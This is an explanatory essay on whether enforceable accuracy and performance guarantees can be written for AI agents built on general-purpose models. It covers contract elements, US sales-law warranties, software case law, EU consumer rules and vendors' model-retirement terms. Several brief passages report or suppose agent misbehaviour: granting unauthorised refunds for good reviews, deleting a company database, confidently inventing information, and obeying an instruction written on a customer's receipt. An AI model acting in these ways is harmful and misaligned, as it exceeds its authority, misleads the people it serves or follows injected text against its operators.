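# Can performance guarantees be written for AI systems whose capabilities are discovered after release?

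## What a performance guarantee contains

A performance guarantee is a promise that a system will do stated work to a stated standard, with a consequence if it does not. Engineering and software firms have given such promises for decades, and companies that buy artificial intelligence now want them too. But many AI products are built on general-purpose language models, and people keep discovering what a released model can do, and how it fails, long after the sale. Whether anyone can write an enforceable guarantee for such a product depends partly on contract law and partly on statistics and testing.

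Suppose a retailer buys an AI agent, a program built on a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent will decide 10,000 refund requests a month, and the seller promises that at least 95% of the decisions will be correct. Both sides accept that this allows up to 500 wrong decisions a month. But a judge could not settle a dispute using that one-sentence promise alone. A promise that a judge could apply has five elements: the measured quantity, the inputs covered, the version and configuration covered, the test, and the remedy.

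### The refund promise in five parts

A performance guarantee needs to define "correct." *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a set of model clauses for companies that buy AI, lists four things accuracy might mean: true facts, a completed task, the right format, or the right category. For refunds, the obvious choice is the right category, approve or refuse, judged against the retailer's written policy. Even then, a single percentage can make an agent look better than it is. If 96 of every 100 requests deserve a refund, an agent that approves everything is 96% correct and meets the guarantee without assessing any requests. The retailer would do better with separate limits on wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

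The parties also have to describe the requests that the 95% figure applies to, and probably the mix of requests as well. Suppose the agent gets 98% of ordinary requests right and 60% of messy ones, where the receipt is missing or the customer has pasted in a long argument with the courier. If messy requests make up 5% of the month's requests, overall accuracy is 96.1%. If they make up 10%, it is 94.2%, and the seller is in breach even though the agent hasn't changed.

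The guarantee must also specify which system it covers. An agent consists of a model version, standing instructions, and the tools and records the retailer has connected to it, and changing any of these can change the results. Bridge and colleagues propose that the buyer may stay on one model version for twelve months after its general release, a right known as version pinning, with 90 days' notice before the seller withdraws it. Notice alone may not help much. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the structure of a clause that the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, put into effect in October 2026. The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs.

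Drafting tends to stall on the test. In the template clauses by Bridge and colleagues, the seller promises a minimum accuracy on a validation set, a collection of cases with agreed right answers. A schedule at the back is meant to specify where the cases come from, who labels them and how often the parties repeat the test, but it is a placeholder marked as still to be drafted. Nobody can write this part in advance for everyone, because the cases depend on each buyer's work. Under the same clauses, the seller measures accuracy and reports it monthly. The buyer may inspect the underlying data, which the parties use to settle disputes.

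The last part of a guarantee is the consequence of missing it. The template by Bridge and colleagues gives the buyer credits of 10%, 25% or 50% of the monthly fee when the service is offline for too long, but no credits for missed accuracy. After two consecutive periods of missed accuracy, the buyer may leave and get a refund of unused prepaid fees. A retailer whose agent's accuracy fell to 80% for one month would therefore receive nothing automatically, though the template preserves the retailer's other legal claims.

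Software engineers divide guarantees into much the same parts. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) defines a machine-readable language for promises about AI agents. Each guarantee combines a scope (which agent), a qualifying condition (when the promise applies) and an objective, such as an average delay of under one second before the first word of a reply, measured over the last ten messages. The parties can attach an uncertainty to each metric, because the same agent can give different results on the same input. The language also includes a measure of drift, calculated as the average over the latest period minus the average over the period before it. A guarantee in this language has no field for a remedy, so although a program could detect a missed objective within seconds, the parties would still need a lawyer to determine the consequences.

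### The legal terms around the promise

A warranty is an assurance about a product that gives the buyer a claim if it proves untrue. Sellers can make one without meaning to. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-313*, one state's enactment of the model sales law used across the United States, an express warranty arises from a statement of fact or a promise, from a description, or from a sample, provided it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. New York's text, as Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313* prints it, adds that the seller need not use the word "warrant" or "guarantee", and that mere opinion or praise creates no warranty. An email stating that the agent decides 95% of refund requests correctly could thus bind the seller, where "the smartest refund agent on the market" would not. (The statute concerns goods, and whether software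 counts as goods is a matter courts have had to work out.)

The law also adds implied warranties of basic quality to a sale unless the parties validly exclude them. A disclaimer is a term that excludes warranties, often by stating that the product is supplied "as is". The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), reports that standard agreements for AI products often disclaim any warranty of accuracy or fitness for purpose, but that more deals now include accuracy thresholds.

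Those thresholds are usually set out in a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract schedule that sets measured targets for a service and the remedy for missing them. Official definitions are looser about the remedy. The international standard quoted in ITU's *Cloud computing* requires only a documented agreement that identifies services and targets. The glossary entry *SLA* from NIST, the US standards institute, mentions expected performance and requirements for reporting, resolution and termination. This looseness matters in practice because, according to Dunne, a technology lawyer at Day Pitney, cloud providers try to structure each SLA so that they are unlikely to miss it and the client has no meaningful remedy if they do.

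A remedy cap can have a similar effect. It limits the total a seller must pay, commonly to a multiple of the fees. Suppose the refund agent costs $5,000 a month and the cap is a year's fees, or $60,000. If accuracy drops to 90% and the 500 extra errors each month are all wrongful approvals averaging $80, the retailer loses $40,000 a month, and its losses reach the cap halfway through the second month. After that, the seller owes nothing more for missing the promised 95%.

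An acceptance test is an agreed test that the system must pass before the buyer has to accept it or pay. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, urges buyers to get proof even earlier, before they sign, because a contract only compensates them after the damage is done. Some contracts make acceptance depend on the buyer's satisfaction instead of a fixed test. The buyer still cannot refuse arbitrarily, because courts apply the standard of a reasonable person when the issue is commercial quality or fitness for operation, according to Lewis & Clark's course outline *Contracts I*. An acceptance test can catch only the problems that appear during the test.

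### Capability, performance and behaviour

People who ask for a guarantee often confuse three properties of an AI system. Capability is what the system can do with the best possible prompting, tools or training. Performance is how often it succeeds in actual use. Behaviour is what it tends to do when it has several options.

The refund agent might be able to recognise a forged receipt if told to compare the typeface with the shop's genuine receipts. That is a capability, whether or not anyone gives the instruction. If the agent decides 9,560 of October's 10,000 requests correctly, its performance is 95.6%. If it is more likely to approve a refund when a customer threatens a bad review, that tendency is behaviour. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report, mentions what seems to be a similar case, in which a customer-service AI granted unauthorised refunds to get positive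 reviews.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account of capability, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried", so one failure does not show that the capability is missing. *Just aware enough* (2026) traces the same idea to a distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, its use of that knowledge on one occasion. Testers cannot observe a capability directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) stresses that they have to infer it from varied results, and that two systems which both score 99% may differ in ability if the test is too easy to separate them. A score on the retailer's validation set is good evidence about the agent's refund decisions but rather poor evidence about what else it could do.

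Behaviour differs from capability in its mathematics too. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is ability, *b* is difficulty, *a* sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is wrong for tendencies, which they call propensities, because too much can do as much harm as too little. They multiply two S-curves, one rising at a lower limit *L* and one falling at an upper limit *U*:

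P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *L*)) · σ(*a*(*U* − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and *A* rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits. One of their test items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, $15 compared with $10 and $5, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. In experiments on six families of models, they used prompts to push the models towards one extreme or the other. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted results on held-out tasks, and tendency and capability together predicted results better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits and uses "propensity" instead of "alignment" because it is a less loaded word.

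The retailer therefore needs a behaviour clause with both a minimum and a maximum, while an accuracy clause needs only a minimum. The seller can also meet the accuracy clause while the agent behaves badly. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 requests mention a review, and the agent gets 400 of those wrong but only 100 of the other 9,000. Total accuracy is exactly 95%, so the seller has kept the promise, even though customers who have learned to threaten a review get the wrong answer 40% of the time.

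### Two kinds of late discovery

Some months into the contract, two discoveries create problems for different parts of the guarantee. An engineer at the retailer gives the agent access to old claims and finds that it can spot when two customers have sent in the same photograph of a broken lamp, which nobody knew it could do. The gap between what a model can do and what tests so far have shown is called the elicitation gap. Around the same time, a clerk notices that the agent reads 03/11 as 11 March and has been refusing customers abroad who bought their goods on 3 November. Nobody had seen this failure because the test set contained only American-style dates.

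| Element | An ability nobody knew of (matching photographs) | A failure nobody had seen (misread dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Still sound for refund decisions; no figure exists for fraud detection | Sound if the errors are wrong decisions; blind if the harm lies elsewhere, as in what the agent tells customers |
| Inputs covered | Disturbed: the retailer starts sending work outside the promise | Disturbed if the seller argues that foreign dates were never included |
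| Version and configuration | Disturbed: access to old claims makes it a different system | Undisturbed until the seller issues a fix |
| Test | Has no cases of this kind | Disturbed: the pass mark rested on unrepresentative cases |
| Remedy | Undisturbed | Disturbed if the loss far exceeds the credit or the cap |

Abilities and failures are not always easy to separate. If the agent turns out to be able to read text inside uploaded images, that ability can lead to a failure when the agent obeys an instruction that a customer has written on a receipt.

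Most of the public cases are failures. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes a trial of automated drive-through ordering that McDonald's and IBM began in 2021. The trial seemed to go well until customers posted orders for bacon-topped ice cream and hundreds of chicken nuggets, and McDonald's ended it after three years. ICAEW also describes an agent that deleted the database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. A monthly accuracy percentage would record that deletion as one wrong action among thousands. The problem there is what the guarantee measures and what remedy it offers, and a larger sample of ordinary tasks would not have fixed it. A percentage can also miss less obvious failures. Fortune's account of the support bot at the coding-tool company Cursor included a warning that such a system, without the right constraints, will "confidently"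 fill gaps with unsupported information. A refund agent could do that in its explanations while getting every decision right.

### The sceptic's argument

From here a sceptic can argue that the whole enterprise is hopeless:

1. A guarantee is enforceable only if an outsider can tell whether the seller met it.
2. An outsider can tell only if the parties stated the behaviour, the inputs and the test at signing.
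3. Nobody knows all of a general-purpose model's abilities and failures at signing.
4. So no enforceable guarantee can cover such a model.

There is good legal support for requiring that an outsider be able to judge whether a guarantee was met. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law excerpted in an NYU Law course outline, terms are reasonably certain if they provide a basis for finding a breach and giving an appropriate remedy. The court in *Stenehjem v. Kyn Jin Cho*, available on vLex, quoted an earlier draft of this test. But it also noted that the treatise it relied on encourages courts to give effect to the parties' intentions where fairness requires it, so a vague promise does not always fail. Nor does the test require perfect measurement. Some promises may also work without a court, because the seller credits the account automatically after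 a bad month or fears losing the renewal.

The requirement that everything be on paper at signing looks easier to challenge. FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d*, from a legal encyclopedia, accepts terms that are "capable in themselves of being reduced to certainty", and the NYU outline says an agreement need only provide a way to make its terms definite by the time performance is due. Parties may even leave the price open. So the retailer and the seller might agree on a procedure instead of a test. For example, an independent reviewer could draw 500 of the previous month's requests and label them. The sceptic can answer that the procedure needs limits too, because a reviewer free to test anything could make the seller liable for anything.

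Few people would deny that AI models can surprise their developers. But car makers give warranties without knowing every way a car will fail, so incomplete knowledge does not by itself rule out a guarantee. A sceptic has to show that the problem is worse for AI, either because the surprises are larger or because they affect the work the buyer paid for. A guaranteed error rate can also cover failures that nobody predicted. If a seller promises that 95% of outputs will be correct, a misread date counts as an error whether or not anyone foresaw it, provided the test cases resemble the real requests. How closely testers can achieve that resemblance is an empirical question.

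The remaining step, to the conclusion, depends on what it means to "cover" a model. If it means a promise about everything the model might do, the argument looks strong. But the refund promise concerns only 10,000 decisions a month, and the retailer may not care what the model knows about chemistry. A gap in a contract also doesn't make it void. CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?* explains that every contract is incomplete and that courts routinely fill the gaps. The sceptic's best reply is that an agent runs on the whole model, so the one the retailer bought to decide refunds can also write to customers and, if someone has connected the tools, move money or delete records. A promise confined to refund decisions leaves those acts out.

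## Software warranties and what courts enforced

Software sellers faced a milder form of the sceptic's problem decades ago, because programs ship with faults that are discovered only in use. American courts have decided many of the resulting disputes under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC). Sections 2-313, 2-314 and 2-315 create warranties, which sellers can disclaim under section 2-316. Section 2-719 lets sellers limit the buyer's remedies for breach.

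### How sales law makes and unmakes a warranty

Section 2-313, the rule on express warranties, may also cover demonstrations. Under the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), all the goods must match any sample or model that became part of the bargain. If the seller showed the retailer its agent deciding fifty old refund requests, the retailer might argue that the delivered agent must do as well as the one demonstrated.

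Section 2-314 adds an implied warranty of merchantability when the seller is a merchant in goods of that kind. The New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014) requires that the goods at least pass without objection in the trade and be fit for their ordinary purposes, so the warranty promises only acceptable quality. Under the code's official comments, which the D.C. Council (1963) prints with its own enactment, the standard is what is generally acceptable in that line of trade, and the price is an "excellent index" of what the seller owes when the intended quality is in doubt.

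Under section 2-315, goods must suit the buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's skill to choose suitable goods. The comment on this section, also in the code of the D.C. Council (1963), uses the example of shoes. People generally wear them to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. A retailer that explains its refund policy and lets the seller pick the AI model would have a fair claim, but not if it insists on a particular brand, because then it isn't relying on the seller's judgment.

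Sellers can exclude both implied warranties under section 2-316. A written exclusion of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, although the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* also allows expressions such as "as is". If the retailer examined the agent as fully as it wished before signing, it also has no implied warranty against defects the examination should have revealed.

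Express warranties are harder to remove, because a disclaimer has no effect if it can't reasonably be reconciled with the promise. If a contract promises 95% accuracy on page 3 and disclaims all warranties on page 30, the promise probably still binds the seller. An accuracy figure that appears only in an email is harder to enforce. If the contract has an integration clause, a term that makes the written contract the parties' complete agreement, the court may refuse to consider the email.

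Section 2-719 lets the parties limit the buyer to a refund, or to repair and replacement, according to the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*. They may also exclude consequential damages, which are the losses that follow from a failure, such as lost profits. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-719*, the buyer regains the code's ordinary remedies if the agreed remedy fails "of its essential purpose". Courts also will not enforce an unconscionable exclusion of consequential damages, roughly one so harsh that it shocks the conscience, but the section does not presume that excluding commercial losses is unconscionable.

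Software licences often combine a repair remedy with an exclusion of consequential damages. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* describes this as a bargain in which the seller charges less because it is protected from prohibitive damages, and the buyer expects the repairs to work. If the seller of the refund agent spent six months failing to fix an error, the buyer would have a good argument that the repair remedy had failed. Courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion of consequential damages still applies in that case.

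Article 2 of the UCC applies to software only if a court treats it as goods. FindLaw's *Performance Warranties in Computer Contracts* cites some courts that applied the UCC even to custom programming, by analogy with specially manufactured goods, and others that called custom software a service outside the UCC. A hosted AI agent is even harder to classify as goods because the seller never delivers a copy. If a court calls the agent a service, Article 2's implied warranties don't apply, but a written promise of 95% accuracy still binds the seller as an ordinary contract term.

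### Terms inside the box

Most packaged software came with a licence that disclaimed nearly every warranty, and buyers often saw it only after they had paid. The early disputes were therefore about whether those terms were part of the contract.

Step-Saver assembled computer systems for doctors' and lawyers' offices. It bought terminals from Wyse and the program Multilink Advanced from The Software Link (TSL). TSL's sales staff allegedly assured Step-Saver that the program was compatible with 90% of off-the-shelf MS-DOS programs. Step-Saver sold 142 systems between November 1986 and March 1987. Complaints began almost immediately, and at least twelve customers sued Step-Saver. The licence on each Multilink box disclaimed every warranty except that the disks were free from defects.

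In *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this licence was not part of the contract. The companies had made their deal through telephone orders, purchase orders and shipments, and a form on the box could not add terms that materially altered it. TSL had twice asked Step-Saver to sign similar disclaimers and had kept selling after Step-Saver refused, which did not help its case. The court sent the warranty claims against TSL back to the trial court, so Step-Saver could argue about the 90% figure but had not yet won any money.

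Five years later, in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, enforced licence terms that the buyer saw only after paying. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold consumers a version for about $150, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the data online. The court held him to the licence because the program displayed the terms on screen and he could have returned the package for a refund.

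The seller brought the suit in *ProCD*, and nobody had complained of a defect, but the court still discussed warranties. It reasoned that if terms inside the box didn't count, sellers would be making broad warranties and would owe consequential damages for any shortfall in performance, which "would drive prices through the ceiling". The court gave no figures to support this prediction.

The third case is probably the most instructive for AI buyers. M.A. Mortenson, a nationwide construction contractor, ordered eight copies of Timberline's Precision Bid Analysis software in July 1993. That December it used the program to prepare a bid for a hospital project in Seattle. On the day of the bid, the program displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" nineteen times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the project, and then learned that its price was about $1.95 million lower than intended.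 ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* gives the total bid as $70 million.

Timberline's licence, which appeared on every diskette pouch and inside the manuals, capped the company's liability at the licence fee. After Mortenson sued, an internal Timberline memo came out. The memo, dated 26 May 1993, 47 days before Mortenson's purchase order, described a bug that occurred only when four conditions coincided. Its writer concluded that the bug did "not appear to be a major problem". Other customers had apparently run into it already, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version.

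In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court of Washington nevertheless upheld the cap. Following *ProCD*, the majority held that Mortenson had accepted the licence by using the program, whether or not anyone there had read it. It also held that the cap was not unconscionable, because that doctrine does not cover latent defects discovered after the contract was made. The majority adopted the reasoning of an earlier case about boat engines, in which the court had found certainty about risk especially important for "experimental" goods with unpredictable performance. Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the signed purchase order was already a binding contract and that the licence was a proposal to change it, which Mortenson still had to accept.

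This reasoning favors AI sellers, because it makes the case for enforcing a cap stronger when the product is less predictable. But it fits the facts of *Mortenson* poorly, since Timberline had already documented the defect and only the buyer was unaware of it. The court also did not decide whether Timberline had breached any warranty, because the cap let the company win without a trial.

The law elsewhere has been less generous to sellers. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* notes a decision that limited remedies can fail when defects are latent. The official comment it prints requires "minimum adequate remedies" for every sale. But the same comment describes exclusions of consequential damages as "merely an allocation of unknown or undeterminable risks", a phrase the Washington majority quoted, so a court can cite it in ruling for or against the seller.

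These cases weaken the sceptic's argument, since none of the judges thought unknown faults made a software warranty unenforceable. The remedies are much less reassuring, because a retailer that proved a breach could still recover no more than the cap.

### Why sellers promise substantial conformity

Sellers usually warrant that a program will "substantially conform" to its documentation, often for a limited period after delivery. They avoid promising that it has no bugs, mainly because they can't verify this by testing. A program with twenty on/off settings has 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about twelve days to test at one per second. With forty settings, it would take about 35,000 years. A bug that depends on four particular conditions, like Timberline's, can easily go undetected in a sensible amount of testing.

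In *Step-Saver*, a founder of TSL, which made Multilink Advanced, had testified that he knew of no program "completely compatible" with it. Step-Saver offered this as evidence that TSL had lied. The Third Circuit distinguished complete compatibility, where two products work together in every possible situation, from practical compatibility, where they work together almost every time. The founder had described complete compatibility as virtually impossible, while the sales staff had promised only practical compatibility.

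The word "substantially" has the same effect in a warranty, because it stops a buyer from treating a minor defect, such as a misspelt menu, as a breach. Referring to the documentation also helps the seller. A manual describes the product, so it may create an express warranty under section 2-313 even if the seller doesn't want one. By writing the warranty explicitly, the seller can at least control what it covers and specify repair as a remedy.

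Like a guaranteed error rate, a promise that software will conform to its documentation can cover failures nobody foresaw. If the refund agent's manual states that it reads dates in the format of the customer's country, the misread dates depart from the manual. But no manual lists everything a general-purpose model does. A traditional accounting program's manual has a page for each function, whereas a language model's documentation might describe how to send it a request but very little about what a correct answer would be, so a promise to conform to that documentation would cover less.

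Hosting changed what software sellers had to promise. A customer with its own copy of a program could keep using it even if the seller's computers failed. Once the program ran on the seller's machines, an outage could stop every customer's work at once, and a warranty of defect-free disks didn't cover that. Sellers began to promise uptime, the share of time for which a service is available. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a thirty-day month. Uptime is easy to enforce because either side can measure it by sending a request every minute, without agreeing on what a correct answer is. But it is a poor substitute for accuracy, since an agent can be online all month and still misread every foreign date.

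### A warranty against known defects

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private law-reform organisation, tried to bring some order to software contract law after only two states had adopted UCITA, a proposed uniform statute. The ALI's members approved its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* in May 2009, according to the project's reporter, Hillman (2010). The principles are not law unless a court adopts them when deciding a case.

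Their most disputed provision, section 3.05(b), requires anyone who supplies software for payment to warrant that they knew of no "material hidden defects" in it when they handed it over. The seller cannot disclaim this warranty. *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, an article by the two drafters in Communications of the ACM, explains the terms. A defect is material if it amounts to a material breach of the agreement. It is hidden if the seller knows of it but no testing that the user did or should have done would have revealed it. The seller can avoid liability by disclosing the defect clearly enough for a reasonable user to understand what it is.

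Software companies objected strongly. CIO's *New software contract principles prompt worries* reported fears of crushing liability, because ordinary software contains so many bugs. CBS News quoted a critic who wondered whether a customer could claim that a seller should have detected a serious bug. That worry looks misplaced, because the warranty covers only defects the seller knew about, and the words "should have" apply only to the user's testing. The critic's other complaint is stronger, because a warranty that no contract can exclude, even one between large companies with good lawyers, breaks with decades of practice under the UCC. The drafters reply that contract and tort law already forbid sellers to conceal defects, so the principle restates existing duties.

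The rule might have made a difference in *Mortenson*, because Timberline knew of the bug before it sold the program and a contractor's ordinary tests would probably not have reproduced all four conditions. The parties would have fought over whether the bug was material, with the memo's dismissive conclusion as evidence against and the $1.95 million as evidence for. The rule would not help the buyer with the refund agent's misread dates. Neither company knew of the problem at signing, so the seller did not breach this warranty even though the agent refused refunds to customers abroad.

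A warranty tied to the seller's knowledge can also discourage sellers from looking for flaws. A seller that tests foreign dates and finds the flaw has to disclose it, fix it or risk paying for it, while a seller that never runs the test owes nothing under this rule. Promising 95% accuracy as well weakens this incentive, because it gives the seller its own reason to find errors early. The rule also benefits buyers of AI systems, since developers do a good deal of testing before release. A retailer given a clear account of every serious flaw the seller knew about would be in a much better position to write its own test.

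The hardest cases involve partial knowledge and changing products. A developer may know that its model gets some dates wrong without knowing which. A reasonable user would hardly learn of the problem with 03/11 from a general notice that "the model can make mistakes", but the developer could reply that it didn't know of that defect either. If the software is hosted, and the seller learns of the flaw in March and the retailer renews in April, the renewal might count as a new transfer, which would bring the March discovery within the warranty. The drafters mainly had delivered software in mind, so a court would have to decide.

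### Europe's rule for digital services

Some places protect consumers from warranty disclaimers. The D.C. Council's *Limitation of exclusion or modification of warranties consumers* generally prevents sellers of consumer goods or services in the District of Columbia from enforcing disclaimers of the implied warranties. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) goes much further for digital products, and member states have had to apply it since January 2022. It protects only consumers, so someone who pays €20 a month for an AI assistant at home could use it, but the retailer could not use it against the seller of the refund agent.

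The directive requires the assistant to match the contract and also to meet an objective standard. It must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of that type, and have the qualities a consumer may reasonably expect, taking the company's advertising into account. It must also match any trial version. The company can depart from the objective standard only if it specifically tells the consumer which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A sentence in the terms of service about possible mistakes would probably not be enough.

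The rules on timing also differ. A service supplied continuously has to conform throughout the contract, and the company must supply the updates needed to keep it that way. If a fault appears during the contract, the company generally has to prove that the service conformed. What the company knew at the start doesn't matter, so if the home assistant began misreading dates in the seventh month, and this fell below the objective standard, the company would be in breach even if the problem was previously unknown.

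The consumer can then demand a correction. If the company can't provide one within a reasonable time, the consumer may claim a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. If the flaw cut the assistant's value by a quarter for three months, the reduction would be only €15. The directive leaves damages to national law, so a consumer who missed a flight because of a misread date would have to claim under that law, or possibly under the separate rules on defective products.

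Companies may still change a service beyond what conformity requires, but only for a valid reason stated in the contract, at no extra cost and with clear notice. If the change harms the consumer's use more than slightly, the consumer has 30 days to leave without charge. This right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms. Keeping the old version resembles version pinning, except that the company decides whether to offer it. If an update made the assistant better at programming but much worse at translation, someone who uses it mainly to translate could have the right to leave.

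### The ordinary purpose of a model sold for any purpose

The directive's objective standard and the UCC's merchantability standard both depend on normal use, and the normal use of a general-purpose model isn't obvious. The UCC comment on fitness describes ordinary purposes as uses that people "customarily" make of the goods. Shoes have few such uses, but people use the same language model to draft letters, write code, translate and tutor children. Suppose the retailer buys plain access to such a model, builds its own refund agent with it, and finds that only 80% of the agent's decisions are correct. It would have to persuade a court that deciding refunds is one of the model's ordinary purposes.

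The merchantability standard arguably does not work for general-purpose AI models. If every common use counts as ordinary, the seller has warranted its model for thousands of tasks, including many it has never tested. If only some core ability counts, such as producing readable text, a model is merchantable even if it invents a refund policy. Ordinary use can also change during a subscription. Matching photographs of broken lamps was not an ordinary use when the retailer signed, but it may be common two years later, and the UCC gives courts little guidance on how to treat such a change.

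Buyers also have difficulty proving that a product is unmerchantable when competing products share its defect, as in *Step-Saver*. Wyse's terminals could show that capital letters were on when they were off, so a user might type a whole document before discovering the mistake. The Third Circuit still found too little evidence that the terminals were unmerchantable, because Wyse had built them to industry specifications and its two main competitors' terminals had the same problem with the program. By that reasoning, if all the leading models misread 03/11 equally often, each would be merchantable despite the error.

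Defenders of merchantability can answer that it has always been flexible. The UCC comments leave the list of requirements open, and usage in the trade can add to it. The Third Circuit assessed a computer terminal against what the industry expected of terminals, even though computers are general-purpose machines too. Most importantly, the quality required depends on how the seller described the goods. A product sold as a "refund agent" has an obvious ordinary purpose, even if the model inside it can also do unrelated tasks.

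If the description is too broad to help, the buyer can rely on the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. *Sales and Leases*, a study outline, reports that courts have struggled to separate ordinary from particular purposes. But a retailer that told the seller what it needed and relied on the seller's choice may not have to make that distinction. If it isn't clear which warranty the parties intended, the UCC comment favours the fitness warranty, unless the buyer supplied the technical specifications.

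The defenders seem right about products with a narrow description, but merchantability gives a buyer of plain model access very little, even before the disclaimers that AI providers commonly add. It also can't hold the seller to the retailer's own accuracy target. Suppose rival refund agents decide between 88% and 92% of requests correctly. An agent that scores 70% would probably be unmerchantable, but one that scores 90% would pass without objection in the trade. The retailer that needs 95% has to get that figure into the contract.

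## What AI contracts promise today

The retailer will not find a 95% accuracy figure in the AI developers' standard terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers receive the company's models and their outputs "as is" and "as available". Anthropic disclaims warranties of merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose, and does not warrant that outputs are accurate or that the service will run without interruption. Customers must judge whether the outputs suit their purpose and tell their own users to check factual statements independently.

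OpenAI offers slightly more. In its May 2025 services agreement, it warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", much as older software firms did. If the documentation states that a model accepts images and it stops accepting them, the customer has a claim. But the misread dates would probably not breach this warranty, because the documentation doesn't cover refund decisions. The agreement also disclaims any guarantee that content will be accurate or that defects will be corrected. ConductAtlas, an archive of online platforms' terms, records the same disclaimer in OpenAI's business terms. Neither company's warranty contains a figure for uptime or speed, so a buyer that wants one has to get it in an order form or a separate SLA.

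Both companies cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and exclude lost profits. Under their terms, these limits still apply if an agreed remedy fails, a point on which courts had disagreed. Disputes go to arbitration. Arbitrators rarely publish their decisions, so later buyers may learn little about how these clauses work in practice.

These terms leave the company that sells the refund agent liable to the retailer for failures of a model it doesn't control. Suppose the company builds the agent on Claude, Anthropic's model, pays Anthropic $1,500 a month and has no other customers. It has promised the retailer 95% accuracy and could owe up to $60,000 if the agent falls short. Anthropic gives it no accuracy warranty, and on any other contract claim against Anthropic it could usually recover no more than a year's fees, or $18,000.

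A product's name may also suggest more than its terms promise. The name ChatGPT for Financial Services might seem to give the product an obvious ordinary purpose, which matters because merchantability depends partly on how a seller describes its goods. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the product's output is for information only and may be inaccurate, delayed or outdated. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must not rely "primarily or solely" on its output for decisions about a patient. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for supervising agents and for the agents' actions and transactions. A retailer that used such an agent to issue refunds would bear the cost of a wrong payment.

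### How long a model stays available

Developers are fairly specific about how much notice they will give before withdrawing a model. In its deprecation policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it may retire any model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

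| Model | Date in version name | Notice given | Shutdown | Days of notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 14 months |
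| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | almost 15 months |

OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 about half the notice it promises for generally available models, and its policy page gives no reason. The dates for the Claude models match Anthropic's current policy, but that policy used to be more generous. An older copy of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page, with a last entry from September 2024, promised at least six months' notice for most models. Anthropic also used to give each model, when it launched, a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away. It now gives a "tentative retirement date", which for Claude Fable 5.2 is "not sooner than November 9, 2027".

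A buyer would therefore be unwise to treat a published notice period as a contract term. Anthropic's commercial terms list the usage policy, the pricing page and several other documents as part of the agreement, but not the page on model retirements. They also allow Anthropic to end the whole agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises for withdrawing one model. A retailer that needs a model for a year should ask for a year's availability in the signed contract.

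The timetable can also depend on where the customer bought the model. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and help site, one small OpenAI model was due to retire on 31 March 2026 for customers with a standard deployment and on 1 October for those with other types. Microsoft also distinguishes a deprecation date, after which new customers can't start using a model, from the later date when it stops working for everyone. Anthropic warns that Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's managed version of Claude follow their own schedules. If a contract names only the model, and not where it was bought or how it is deployed, the customer may not know when the refund agent will stop working.

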